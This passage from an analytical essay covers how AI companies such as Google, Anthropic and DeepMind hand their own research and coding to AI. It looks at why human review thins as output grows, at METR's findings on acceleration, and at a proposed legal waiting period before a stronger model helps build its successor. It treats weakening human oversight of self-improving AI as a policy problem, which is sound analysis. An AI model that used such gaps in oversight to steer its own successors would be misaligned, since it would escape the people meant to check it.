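AI companies are a good place to look for gradual delegation because they have handed over so much of their own work and publish some of the numbers. In April 2026, Google reported that 75% of its new production code was "AI-generated and engineer-approved", up from 50% the previous autumn (Blake, 2026, *AI Coding Writes 75% of Google Code but Fails Security*). By June, Claude was writing 80% of Anthropic's code (Stan, 2026, *Claude writes 80% of its code, calls for AI pause*). In October, Google DeepMind said that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute (Decrypt, 2026, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*).

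These figures are compatible because one measures who writes the code and the other measures whether a person takes part. The 88% doesn't measure how much that person did, so an engineer who typed one sentence of guidance might count the same as one who redesigned the change. A correction to a help page also counts as much as a change to how a model learns. The figure covers only code, but people also shape a model by choosing which experiments to run, what data to use and when the results are good enough.

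The amount of work done without people can grow greatly even if the percentage involving people stays the same. Anthropic's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter, on average, as they did from 2021 to 2025, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. If the number of changes at a company grew eightfold and people took part in 88% of them, the other 12% would nearly equal all the changes the company used to make (0.12 × 8 = 0.96).

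People's attention doesn't grow at the same rate. Boonstra (2026), a software engineer at Google, says her team's bottleneck has moved from writing code to reviewing it. Suppose an engineer goes from spending a fifth of the week on reviews to spending all of it. The engineer then has five times as much time to review eight times as much code, so each line gets about five-eighths of the attention it used to, even though a person still approves every change.

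Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, argue that existing data, mostly scores on capability tests, may not show whether people's ability to oversee AI research keeps up with its pace. They propose measuring oversight as well as automation. It would be useful to measure how often a person's involvement changed the outcome, for example by stopping an experiment or sending a change back.

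Google's statements differ on how much AI has sped up its research. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI has not significantly accelerated the research process as a whole and that people remain involved. But in late November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He may have been using the term more loosely, since in that article it covers AI that helps scientists build the next model.

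The evaluation organisation METR found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI probably accounted for most of the increase (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Anthropic's reason is understandable, but the redactions prevent the public from checking how far the delegation has gone.

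People still seem to supply many of the important ideas in AI research. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test in which AI agents tried to invent a training method as good as one human researchers had recently published. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gains, despite thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. This is an early result from one method, but it suggests AI companies would struggle to do without their researchers today.

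### A wait before the next model

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a way to put a human decision back into this process. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlines a law under which a leading developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The law would also require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training, though Amodei opposes a general pause.

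The wait would interrupt the process at the point where one model's faults could pass into its successor. It would also change the payoffs in the toy example, because a company that waited would know that its American rivals had to wait too, but foreign developers would be exempt. As with a held bank payment, the wait's usefulness depends on what people do during it, so the evaluators and the power to block training matter as much as the number of days.

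A fixed wait has more effect as development gets faster. If building each much stronger model takes 180 days, a 90-day wait lengthens the cycle by half, to 270 days. If AI help cuts the building time to 30 days, the same wait quadruples the cycle, from 30 days to 120. Even if building took no time, a company could hand its research to a much stronger model only about four times a year.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The criticism has some force, since Anthropic would be subject to the law its chief executive is proposing, and a large company can afford assessments and resident evaluators more easily than a new competitor can. It applies less well to the wait, which would slow down whichever company has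 the strongest model and give the others two or three months to catch up.

Defining "much stronger" is the harder problem. If the law compared each model only with the one before it, a company could build ten in a row, each 10% better than the last by the law's measure, and never have to wait. The tenth would be about 2.6 times as good as the starting model. Comparing each new model with the last one evaluators reviewed would prevent this.
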